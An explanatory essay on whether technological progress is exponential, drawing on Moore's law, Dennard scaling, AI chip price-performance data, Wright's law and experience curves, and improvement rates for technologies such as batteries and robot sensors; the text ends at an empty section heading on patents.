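# Is Technological Progress Exponential? The Evidence from Computing and Robot Sensors

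## What does it mean to say that a capability grows exponentially?

A capability grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each equal period of time. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way, as do bacteria while they have plenty of food. Many people believe that technology does too. Their usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, but some writers extend the pattern far beyond chips. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) makes the general claim that "technological change is exponential".

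According to Kurzweil, most forecasters assume the present pace will continue, so they expect the 21st century to bring a hundred years' worth of progress. Kurzweil himself expected around 20,000 years' worth, at the pace of 2001. Nobody can check either number as stated, because "a year of progress" has no unit. A claim of exponential growth is testable only when it refers to a performance measure, meaning a number that people have recorded over many years, such as dollars per unit or metres of error.

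### The formula and the doubling time

Let $q$ be the value of the measure at time $t$, and $q_0$ its value at a starting time $t_0$. *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (2016) uses the standard form:

$$q = q_0 \exp(k(t - t_0))$$

Here exp means the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets, and $k$ is the improvement rate. The gain at any moment is proportional to the level already reached, so a machine that is three times as good improves three times as fast in absolute terms. When growth is slow, $k$ is almost the same as the yearly percentage increase (a $k$ of 0.03 is about 3% a year), but when growth is fast, the yearly increase is well above $k$ (a $k$ of 0.7 is roughly 100% a year).

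The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by $k$, or about 0.69/$k$. It does not depend on the starting level, so going from 1 to 2 takes as long as going from 500 to 1,000. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth gives roughly the doubling time in years, so a quantity growing 7% a year doubles in about ten years. For a falling price, the same arithmetic gives the halving time.

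A capability grows exponentially when it improves by a constant percentage each year, even if that percentage is small. In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means "very fast". *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year in different technologies. Growth at either rate is exponential, even though doubling takes more than 22 years at the lower rate and less than a year and a half at the higher.

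Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives $\ln q = \ln q_0 + k(t - t_0)$, which is the equation of a straight line with slope $k$. This is why people plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000, so steady percentage growth rises by the same height every year. If the curve bends downwards, the percentage rate is falling, even if the absolute gains are still getting bigger. If it bends upwards, growth is faster than exponential. Kurzweil makes this stronger claim about computing, describing in his essay a growth rate that itself grows.

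A logarithmic scale makes large deviations from a trend look small. On a chart that covers six powers of ten, a value 30% above the trend sits only about 2% of the chart's height above the line. Readers can therefore conclude that the data follow the trend much more closely than they do.

### Four paths from 1 to 1,000

Growth can also follow three other patterns. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. A step is a large improvement in a short time, with little change before or after. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens towards a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve, whose early part is very hard to tell from an exponential.

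AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the research group searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and measured their size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been gaining 2 a year, and five years later a new machine takes it to 800. That gain of 200 would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts records jumps of more than ten years and treats those of more than a hundred as large. A researcher using this method still has to judge which stretch of the past sets the old rate, and whether progress over that stretch was linear or exponential.

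A measure that rose from 1 to 1,000 over the past twenty years could have followed several paths. If it grew exponentially, it rose about 41% a year and doubled about every two years (ten doublings give 1,024). If it grew linearly, it gained about 50 a year. It could also have stayed at 1 for ten years, then jumped to 1,000 and stayed there, or followed an S-curve that was steepest in year ten and has a ceiling just above today's value.

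| Year | Exponential | Linear | Step in year 10 | S-curve, ceiling 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 251 | 1 | 31 |
| 10 | 32 | 501 | jumps from 1 to 1,000 | 501 |
| 15 | 178 | 750 | 1,000 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30, if the pattern holds | 31,623 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

All the curves in the table have the same values at years 0 and 20. Someone with only those two readings could correctly calculate a "doubling time of two years" even if the capability had jumped in a single step and never doubled every two years. But the curves give very different forecasts. By year 30, the exponential is 21 times as high as the straight line and almost 32 times as high as the step or the S-curve.

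More readings help if they fall in the right years. A reading in year ten easily distinguishes the exponential, at 32, from the straight line, at 501. But this particular S-curve also passes through 501 that year, so distinguishing it from the straight line requires a reading from around year five or fifteen. Readings taken close together are even less useful. Between years 19 and 20 the exponential rises from 708 to 1,000, and halfway through that year it is only 1.5% below a straight line drawn between the two values. Kurzweil uses the fact that an exponential looks straight over a brief period to explain why people expect linear progress. For the same reason, a brief record that fits an exponential will usually fit a straight line about as well.

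The shape of the curve can also depend on how broadly one defines the technology. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes that researchers have sometimes described single components or product generations with S-curves, but it treats the performance of whole technologies as exponential, at rates that vary from one to the next. The two descriptions are compatible if a new generation takes over each time an old one levels off. Kurzweil expects this pattern, with a new approach replacing each one that reaches its limits. The mathematics doesn't determine whether a replacement arrives in time, so that has to be checked in each case.

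### Choosing a performance measure

Even a complete record can show whether growth is exponential only for the quantity someone chose to record. AI Impacts illustrates this with the cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton fibre. It lists eight things one might track, including the cotton a gin can process per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injured workers. We might expect a better gin to change all eight, but there is no reason for them to change at the same rate or follow the same shape of curve.

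For computers, Kurzweil prefers to measure calculations per second per unit of cost rather than count transistors, because this measure reflects clever design as well as finer manufacturing. It makes sense for a buyer, but it also depends on pricing, so a price war would look like technical progress.

Some measures, such as a success rate, cannot grow exponentially for long because they have an upper limit. If a robot completes 90% of its trips one year, 99% a few years later and 99.9% after that, its success rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points between the last two measurements, but its failure rate falls tenfold each time. The success rate is more useful for tracking how many deliveries arrive, and the failure rate for tracking how many robots need rescuing.

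### Parts and whole systems

A capability is something a whole system can do in the world, such as driving a route without help. Most of the forecasts people care about concern capabilities, but most of the famous exponential curves describe component performance, which is how well one part, such as a chip or a sensor, does on its own measure.

In computer chess, exponential growth in computing power has come with only linear growth in playing strength, as measured by the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) traces chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Their computing power grew by an average of 38% a year, while their ratings rose by an average of 37.6 Elo points a year. Ten times the computing power came with about 242 more points, whether the program was weak or strong to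 begin with.

This is because such programs choose a move by looking ahead through possible continuations, and the number of continuations multiplies with every turn. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean examining a million. Each additional move would require ten times as much computing as the last.

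The growth in this example looks linear partly because the Elo scale is itself logarithmic. By its standard formula, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A steady gain of 37.6 points a year is therefore exponential growth of about 24% a year when expressed as odds against an opponent who never improves. Still, 24% is well below 38%, and Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in weather prediction, which involves no rating scale. Ten times the computing power improved three-day forecasts by a third of a degree.

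### Four sensors that tell a robot where it is

Robots are useful for comparing parts with whole systems, because a moving robot depends heavily on a few sensors to tell where it is and what is in its way. *Mobile Robot Positioning*, a 1997 survey by Borenstein, Everett and colleagues, sorted the methods for finding position into two groups. Relative methods start from a known point and add up the robot's own movements, so small errors accumulate. Absolute methods use outside references such as satellites or landmarks, which may be out of view. The survey found no single good method, and developers usually combined one from each group.

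Sonar sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo to measure the distance to whatever reflected it. An echo from a wall ten metres away takes about 0.06 seconds to return. A robot needs these distances to avoid obstacles and work out its position from the walls around it.

Lidar does the same with laser light, which travels to that wall and back in about 67 billionths of a second. Because a laser beam is narrow, a lidar can sweep it across the surroundings and record the distances to many separate points, which together give their shape. The robot can steer by that shape, or compare it with a stored map to find its own position.

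A GPS receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from satellites and multiplies each time by the speed of light to get a distance. *How GPS Works*, a US government poster, explains that distances from at least four satellites fix a position in three dimensions. Three would be enough for the position alone, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, but the receiver needs a fourth to correct its own clock, because a clock error of a millionth of a second would shift each distance by 300 metres. GPS gives an outdoor robot a position on the Earth that does not become less accurate as the robot travels farther.

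Inertial sensors measure a body's motion without any outside signal. Accelerometers measure acceleration, and gyroscopes measure the rate of rotation. A computer adds up the rotation to get the robot's heading, and adds up the acceleration once to get its speed and again to get its position. This keeps a robot on course in a tunnel or between two GPS readings.

The double addition makes inertial sensors very sensitive to bias, a steady error in the reading. Woodman (2007) shows in *An introduction to inertial navigation* that a constant accelerometer bias $\epsilon$ produces a position error of $\epsilon t^2/2$ after a time $t$. If the system's tilt estimate is off by just 0.05 degrees, it records a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration, and the formula gives a position error of 3.9 metres after 30 seconds. (Woodman prints 7.7 metres, which leaves out the division by two.) The error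 grows faster and faster, but with the square of time, not exponentially. This growth occurs within a single journey and is separate from how quickly the sensors improve over the years.

Woodman also tested a small inertial unit that was standing still. After 60 seconds, its calculated position had drifted by more than 150 metres on average. Adding readings from the unit's own magnetometers, which sense direction from the Earth's magnetic field, cut the error to around 5 metres. This thirtyfold improvement required no better gyroscopes or accelerometers, so a chart of gyroscope bias over the years would not have shown it.

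"Is technological progress exponential?" is therefore too broad a question for a single yes or no. We have to ask which measures have grown exponentially, over what period, and what we can forecast from that record, both for individual parts and for the machines that depend on them.

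## Has computing power grown exponentially, and does it still?

Computing power has grown exponentially for most of its history by any of the usual measures, but these measures grew at different rates and slowed at different times. Clock speed almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s, while the number of transistors on a chip kept rising. Computing power per dollar is still growing exponentially, at least for AI chips, at about the same rate as in the late 20th century.

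### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published an article in which he plotted the number of components per chip and extended the line by ten years. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a set of electronic components made together on one piece of silicon. In his 2017 essay *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that the plot had only four real data points: 8 components in 1962, 16 in 1963, 32 in 1964 and 64 in 1965. Ten more yearly doublings would give about 65,000 components in 1975.

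Moore forecast ten more doublings from only three, and the forecast held. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, and "Moore's law" now usually means this version, which counts only transistors. Some sources, such as Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law*, give 18 months instead. Over twenty years, a quantity grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every two years, but about 10,000-fold if it doubles every 18 months.

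Moore also argued that each transistor would get cheaper as manufacturers put more of them on a circuit, according to an extract from *MIT Technology Review* in Slashdot's *We're Not Prepared For the End of Moore's Law*. This gave manufacturers an economic reason to keep adding transistors even if nobody needed a bigger chip.

### Four measures of computing power

**Transistors per chip.** Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. The count doubled every 2.04 years on average, almost exactly Moore's revised rate. But the H100 is also nearly 70 times as large as the 4004, and the number of transistors per unit of area doubled about every 2.7 years.

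Density growth slowed in the 2010s. Feldman (2017) reported that density no longer doubled every 18 months to two years. Intel appeared to be planning a fourth generation of processors on essentially the same manufacturing process it had introduced in 2014. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, the company later scheduled volume production on its next process for no earlier than mid-2019, almost five years after the previous one.

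**Clock speed.** A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes per second. The 4004 ran at 740,000 cycles a second, and Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004, so clock speed grew about 30% a year and doubled every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor peaked at 6.2 billion, so growth had slowed to 2.5% a year. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) says the gains that people expected from Moore's law ended around 2005, which is right for clock speed but too early for transistor counts.

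**Computation per dollar.** Brooks's 2008 slides, *Technology and Other Trends*, give a growth factor of 1.45 a year for instructions per second per dollar from 1950 to 2000, which is a doubling time of just under 1.9 years. Nobody had made an integrated circuit in 1950, so exponential growth by this measure began before the chips Moore described.

Processor performance has grown faster in some periods than in others. Pillai (2011), in *A model of technological progress in the microprocessor industry*, measured how fast Intel and AMD processors ran a given set of programs. Performance grew roughly exponentially within each of three periods, but the growth rate almost doubled between 1971–1989 and 1990–2000, then fell by more than half in 2001–2008. The price of a unit of performance also fell fastest in the 1990s.

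**Computation per watt.** The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that the number of computations per unit of electricity doubled about every 1.6 years from the 1940s to around 2000. Over the next decade and a half, each doubling took more than two and a half years. This slowdown directly affects mobile robots, because their computers and motors share a battery.

| Measure | Doubling time while growth was fast | What changed |
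|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1 year until 1975, then about 2 years | Density growth slowed in the 2010s |
| Clock speed | 2.7 years, 1971–2004 | Almost flat since 2004 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.9 years, 1950–2000 | Slower for microprocessors after 2000 |
| Computation per watt | 1.6 years, 1940s–2000 | More than 2.5 years after 2000 |

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about three decades, smaller transistors used proportionally less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call the effect Dennard scaling. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

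$$N C V^2 f$$

where $N$ is the number of transistors, $C$ is the capacitance of each one (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage by one volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed.

If a new generation of chips shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old length, two transistors fit where one did, because 0.7 squared is about a half. Capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value, engineers can lower the voltage by the same factor, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times switching speed, so each transistor uses about half as much power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5). A chip of the same size then has twice as many transistors and runs 1.4 times as fast without giving off more heat.

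This ended when the voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which must fall with the supply voltage for the transistor to stay fast. But a transistor also leaks some current while it is off, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold falls. By the mid-2000s, leakage accounted for a large part of the power chips used. Supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts to a little over 1 volt, and they have fallen little since.

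The table shows what one generation of shrinking does with and without the lower voltage.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls, clock speeds up | Voltage stays, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

With the voltage fixed, raising the clock speed as before would have doubled the heat per square millimetre with each generation of chips. After a few generations, no fan could have cooled them. Manufacturers could still make transistors smaller, so they kept adding more to each chip but held the clock speed down. Even then, power per area would have risen by 40% per generation, so designers had to save energy in other ways, such as switching off idle parts of the chip.

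The same arithmetic explains much of the slowdown in computation per watt. The energy for one switching operation is proportional to $CV^2$, where $C$ is capacitance and $V$ is voltage. Under Dennard scaling, this energy fell to about a third of its previous value with each generation, but with a fixed voltage it falls only to 0.7 of that value.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Several cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. If half of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than twice as fast. Brooks put "solution" in quotation marks on the 2008 slide about this change because nobody had solved parallel programming in general, but he expected robots to benefit from multiple cores. A robot has several demanding jobs to do at once, such as processing video and mapping its surroundings,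 and its designers can give each job its own core.

According to Pillai, performance growth slowed after 2000 because microprocessor firms became less efficient at turning innovations in chip-making equipment into performance, while the equipment makers kept innovating as fast as before. This explanation fits the end of Dennard scaling, which left the firms with more transistors that they could not run any faster. The dates match only loosely, because Pillai's slow period begins in 2001 but clock speeds rose until 2004.

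### How separate generations make a smooth curve

Chip technology advances in steps. Pillai documents fourteen generations of manufacturing equipment that Intel adopted between 1971 and 2007. Over that period, the size of its transistors fell from 10 thousandths of a millimetre to 0.045 thousandths. Within each generation, the smallest size Intel could make stayed the same. The 222-fold reduction in size lets about 49,000 times as many transistors fit in the same area, an average increase of 2.3-fold for each of the thirteen changes of equipment.

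Jumps by the same factor at regular intervals form a staircase that follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and on a chart covering 36 years each step is small enough to overlook. Intel's jumps were less regular. It changed equipment four times in the first eighteen years and nine times in the next eighteen, so density doubled about every 2.7 years until 1989 and every 2.0 years afterwards.

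Even irregular inventions can produce steady growth on average. In Pillai's model, innovations in equipment arrive at random, and each one shrinks the smallest possible transistor by the same factor. A chip company buys new equipment only when its own has fallen far enough behind the best available. If innovations arrive $\lambda$ times a year on average and each multiplies the transistor's length by $\delta$, then the logarithm of the length falls by an average of $\lambda \ln(1/\delta)$ a year. With $\delta = 0.7$, one innovation every two years doubles transistor density about every two years. Regular innovation gives exponential growth here only because the model assumes that each innovation brings the same percentage improvement, however small transistors already are.

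Memory chip capacity grew in even bigger steps, normally fourfold, such as from 16K to 64K, where K stands for 1,024 bits. According to Brooks, this was because manufacturers needed time to recover the cost of a factory, and designers wanted to double the number of memory cells in both directions to keep the layout balanced. Customers might wait years for the next increase.

### Why the growth lasted so long

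Digital circuits can shrink unusually far because a circuit element only has to distinguish "yes" from "no". Brooks compares this to seeing whether there is a pile of sand on a table. Half as much sand would work just as well, as would half of that. Batteries can't shrink in the same way, because storing a given amount of energy takes a certain number of atoms. Moore's original article made an exception for energy storage for this reason.

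Chips also benefit from being flat, because greater precision fits more components along both their length and their width. Equipment that works 5,793 times as finely can fit 5,793 times as many components along each side of a chip, or about 33.6 million times as many in total, which is 25 doublings. But components can't keep shrinking forever, and Brooks thought they had reached their limit by 2017.

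This room to shrink made the growth possible, but it doesn't explain why companies kept to such a regular pace. Brooks's 2008 slides give three explanations for exponential growth.

The most familiar explanation for exponential growth is that a technology improves in proportion to how widely people have adopted it. Sales pay for research, and engineers use today's computers to design better ones. This would give exponential growth directly. But Brooks notes that the feedback from computers to better computers was "not in play in 1965", so it cannot have started the growth, though it may have kept it going later.

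Another explanation is that the industry uses the law itself as a schedule. Brooks recalls that makers of 16K memory chips all knew when customers would expect 64K, so they knew when to have samples ready. A company designing a desktop computer could plan two years ahead because it knew roughly what memory, disks and processors it would be able to buy. This explains the regularity of the curve well, and it also means that the forecast partly produced the trend. But a shared schedule only works while engineers can meet it. Intel's new process came years late even though the company knew the schedule.

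Finally, an industry can benefit from growth that another industry produces. Brooks's list for robots includes processor cores, onboard memory, wireless bandwidth and cheap cameras, and robot makers paid for little of the research behind any of them. AI developers similarly benefited from graphics processors, which chip makers had improved for video games. Even microprocessor firms rely on others to some extent, if Pillai is right that their progress depends on the equipment makers. This explains how exponential growth spreads from one industry to another, but some industry still has to produce it.

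The steady improvement also discouraged alternatives. Brooks describes several attempts at a different kind of computer, including the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, both from MIT. Each failed because ordinary computers soon caught up. Their failure probably helped sustain the trend by keeping money and engineers on the same kind of chip.

### What a dollar buys in AI chips

The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The figures are in constant 2025 dollars. A comparison of two Nvidia chips over a longer period shows the same growth rate. The GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance.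 That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, an increase of 49% a year over nine years.

Brooks's figure for 1950 to 2000 was 45% a year. One measure counts the instructions of general-purpose computers, and the other uses the peak arithmetic performance listed on the specification sheets of specialised chips. The similar growth rates therefore don't prove that a single trend has continued for 75 years, but they are evidence against the idea that computation per dollar stopped growing exponentially when clock speeds levelled off.

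Growth is uneven over short periods. Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then at roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Data from the first eighteen months alone would have suggested that progress had almost stopped.

Pricing also affects the measure. Epoch AI counts what Google pays its suppliers for a TPU, while the price of a GB300 includes Nvidia's high profit margin. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e chip appears to give 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300.

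Performance per watt is also still rising. According to figures in Epoch AI's table of chip production, the H100 has about 3.2 times the computing power of its predecessor, the A100, and uses 1.75 times as much electricity, so it delivers about 80% more computing power per watt.

### More computing power, or just more money?

The total computing power of new AI chips has grown much faster than the performance of a single chip. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) estimates that the amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, doubling in less than five months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests that they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

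Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database gets these totals by converting every chip into an equivalent number of H100s, using peak specifications. It counts chips that companies have delivered, including some that are not yet running. In most of its estimates for individual chips, the high end of the uncertainty range is about twice the low end.

The growth rate also depends on what is measured. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips run such programs better than expected from their peak arithmetic speed.

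Sales of computing power can grow because chips get better or because customers spend more. Epoch AI's quarterly figures make it possible to separate the two. Customer spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

| Period | Spending per quarter | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
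| Early 2023 to early 2024 | × 5.9 | × 1.03 | × 6.1 |
| Early 2024 to late 2025 | × 2.7 | × 2.5 | × 6.6 |
| Whole period | × 16 | × 2.5 | × 40 |

Almost all of the surge in 2023 came from higher spending. Part of the surge may reflect incomplete data, because Epoch AI's figures for several manufacturers begin only in 2024, but quarterly spending on the H100 and its close relative the H200 alone rose almost ninefold. After early 2024, higher spending and more computing power per dollar contributed about equally to growth.

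Large AI supercomputers show a similar split. In a 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI reported that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months, while the cost of buying one had doubled every 13 months. Performance per dollar therefore grew by only about a third each year. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) attributes the increase to 65% more chips and a shift to more powerful ones. Computing power per chip therefore rose by about 21%.

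Spending cannot grow this fast for long. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that building up computing power faster would require dramatic economic changes. Even without acceleration, investment growing 75% a year from that level would exceed the world economy's present annual output within nine years. If spending levelled off and chips kept improving at 49% a year, the computing power sold each quarter would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months.

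## Do other technologies improve exponentially too?

Many technologies outside computing have improved roughly exponentially, but most much more slowly than computing. Bill Gates thought otherwise in 2010, saying "Exponential improvement – that is rare" and that computing had confused people about other industries. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, quote him and disagree. In their data, beer production and offshore gas pipelines follow the same kind of curve as information technology but improve more slowly.

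### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They measure performance by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, which lets them compare products as different as beer and transistors but ignores most changes in quality. For example, unit cost greatly understates how much a transistor on a modern chip does for its price.

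They tested six formulas for predicting cost. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost depend only on time:

$$y = B \exp(-mt)$$

Here $y$ is the unit cost, $B$ is its starting value and $m$ is the rate at which it falls. Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs. It makes cost depend on cumulative production $x$, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

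$$y = B x^{-w}$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the first unit. Doubling $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$, whether production goes from 100 to 200 units or from one million to two million. The usual explanation is learning by doing, meaning that people find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it.

A third formula, Goddard's law, uses annual production, on the theory that big factories make each unit more cheaply than small ones. Two others combine cumulative production with either time or annual production, and the last is Wright's law with a delay of one year.

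The researchers compared the formulas by hindcasting. They chose a past year, fitted each formula to the data up to then, forecast costs for the following years, and checked the forecasts against the actual costs. They measured error as the size of the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so a forecast of three times the actual cost counts as the same error as a forecast of a third of the actual cost.

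The square root of this error grew by about 0.025 for each extra year of forecasting, which Nagy and colleagues call 2.5% a year. Every formula already had a large error at the start, and an error whose square root grows steadily grows by a larger amount each year, so the figure doesn't mean that a ten-year forecast is off by 25%. Their forecast for home solar electricity gives a better sense of the error's size. Using data ending in 2009, they expected a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

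Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods, which suggests that past production matters as well as the current size of the factories. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but with so few years of data, its extra term mostly fitted random variation. It forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final ranking.

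Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Some of the best forecasts were for beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium, whose costs changed slowly, which kept the errors small. The exponential curve fitted some of the 62 series very well and others rather poorly.

### Why the two laws agree

Moore's law and Wright's law sound like rival theories, but in 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that they can be the same curve. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate $g$, from a starting value $A$:

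$$x = A \exp(gt)$$

Solving this for time gives $t = \ln(x/A)/g$. Putting that into Moore's law gives

$$y = B \exp\left(-\frac{m}{g}\ln\frac{x}{A}\right) = B\left(\frac{x}{A}\right)^{-m/g}$$

This is Wright's law with the exponent $w = m/g$. If costs fall exponentially while production grows exponentially, Wright's law has to hold, even if nobody learned anything from making the product.

Nagy and colleagues checked this by measuring $w$ directly for each technology and comparing it with $m/g$. The two values nearly matched, so we can't tell from their data whether production lowers costs or costs fall for other reasons while production happens to grow. Falling costs could also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

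Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found the same match in 51 products and explained why cumulative production is so often close to exponential. It is a running total, so one bad year barely affects it. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth on a logarithmic scale was 0.256 for production but only 0.040 for cumulative production. When cumulative production grows that steadily, it provides almost the same information as the date, and Wright's law again forecast only slightly better than Moore's.

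### From exponent to learning rate

Engineers usually express Wright's law as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which uses learning rates to project the cost of future fusion plants, gives the standard conversion. With $w$ as a positive number, it is

$$LR = 1 - 2^{-w}$$

For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues measured a cost decline of $m = 0.121$ and growth in cumulative production of $g = 0.318$. Dividing $m$ by $g$ gives $w = 0.38$, so cost fell by $1 - 2^{-0.38}$, or about 23%, with each doubling of cumulative production. Cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, so cost fell 11% a year.

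The table applies the same calculation to four products in their data, with the rates converted to ordinary yearly percentages.

| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in cumulative production | Exponent $w$ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.85 | 44% |
| Solar panels | 11% | 37% | 0.38 | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 0.07 | 5% |
| Neoprene rubber | 2% | 1.5% | 1.45 | 63% |

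Neoprene has the highest learning rate in the table but improved the most slowly, because its cumulative production would take about 46 years to double. We can therefore infer little about the speed of progress from a learning rate unless we also know how fast production is growing. Neoprene's learning rate is also partly an artifact of the method. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much manufacturers had made before the records began, and their adjustment raises the exponent most for products whose output grows slowly.

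### What would happen if production stalled?

The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. If solar production kept growing as before for another ten years, both laws would put the cost at 30% of its starting value. But suppose factories made the same number of panels each year. After growth at the earlier rate, all the panels ever made amount to about 3.1 years of current output, so ten more years would raise the total to about 4.2 times its starting value. Wright's law would then put the cost at 58% of its starting value. If the factories closed, Wright's law would predict no further progress. Moore's law would still give 30% in both cases.

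Nagy and colleagues could not test this, because production rarely fell in their data. The Second World War provides a better test, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* Armies bought aircraft and ships because of the war, largely regardless of price. Production also rose and then fell, according to a seminar abstract from INET Oxford, the economics institute where some of the researchers worked. This separates the effect of time from the effect of production. They found that both contributed to falling costs, in roughly similar proportions. If that also holds in peacetime, a government can speed up a technology's progress by buying more of it, but costs would still fall somewhat without the extra orders.

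Other evidence favors Moore's law. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) tried other measures of effort, including revenue and the number of patents. In some technologies, performance grew exponentially even though the number of patents did not, and Sahal's relation gave poor estimates. They concluded that Moore's law better describes long-term progress across many designs, while Wright's law may suit a single design in a single factory. But patents are a rough substitute for production, so this is weaker evidence against learning by doing than a case in which production itself stalled.

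### How fast different technologies improve

Magee and colleagues studied 28 domains, each grouping products that do the same job using the same science. They mostly measured technical performance, sometimes divided by cost. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the improvement rates for these domains and two added later. Among the original 28, electric motors improved most slowly and optical telecommunications fastest.

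| Technology | What they measured | Improvement rate $k$ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | Data rate × distance, per dollar | 65% | 1.1 years |
| Wireless telecommunications | Data rate | 50% | 1.4 years |
| Processors | Transistors per chip | 36% | 1.9 years |
| Passenger aircraft | Passengers × speed | 12% | 5.7 years |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 7% | 10 years |
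| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 3.1% | 22 years |

These percentages are values of $k$, so the 65% for optical telecommunications means a yearly gain of about 92%. A mobile robot uses several of these technologies at once, and its motors and batteries are among the slowest to improve.

All 28 domains passed the researchers' tests for a good exponential fit. But R², a common measure of fit, can be high even when growth is linear. It gives the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect score. Fitting an exponential to the numbers from 1 to 20, which grow linearly, gives an R² of 0.87, and six of the 28 domains score lower than that. A high R² is stronger evidence of exponential growth when the total improvement is large, because linear growth then scores lower. Twenty equally spaced numbers from 1 to 1,000 score only 0.58. The evidence is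 therefore strongest for technologies that have improved a thousandfold or more, most of which improve quickly.

Triulzi and Magee also explain that the rates come only from record-breaking data points. This makes sense for tracking the best available technology, but a list of records can only go up. If nobody breaks the record for fifteen years, the list has a gap where an ordinary chart would show a plateau. Many of the series are short or old. The 3D printing series has five points, and the passenger aircraft series ends in 1975.

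### Estimating rates from patents

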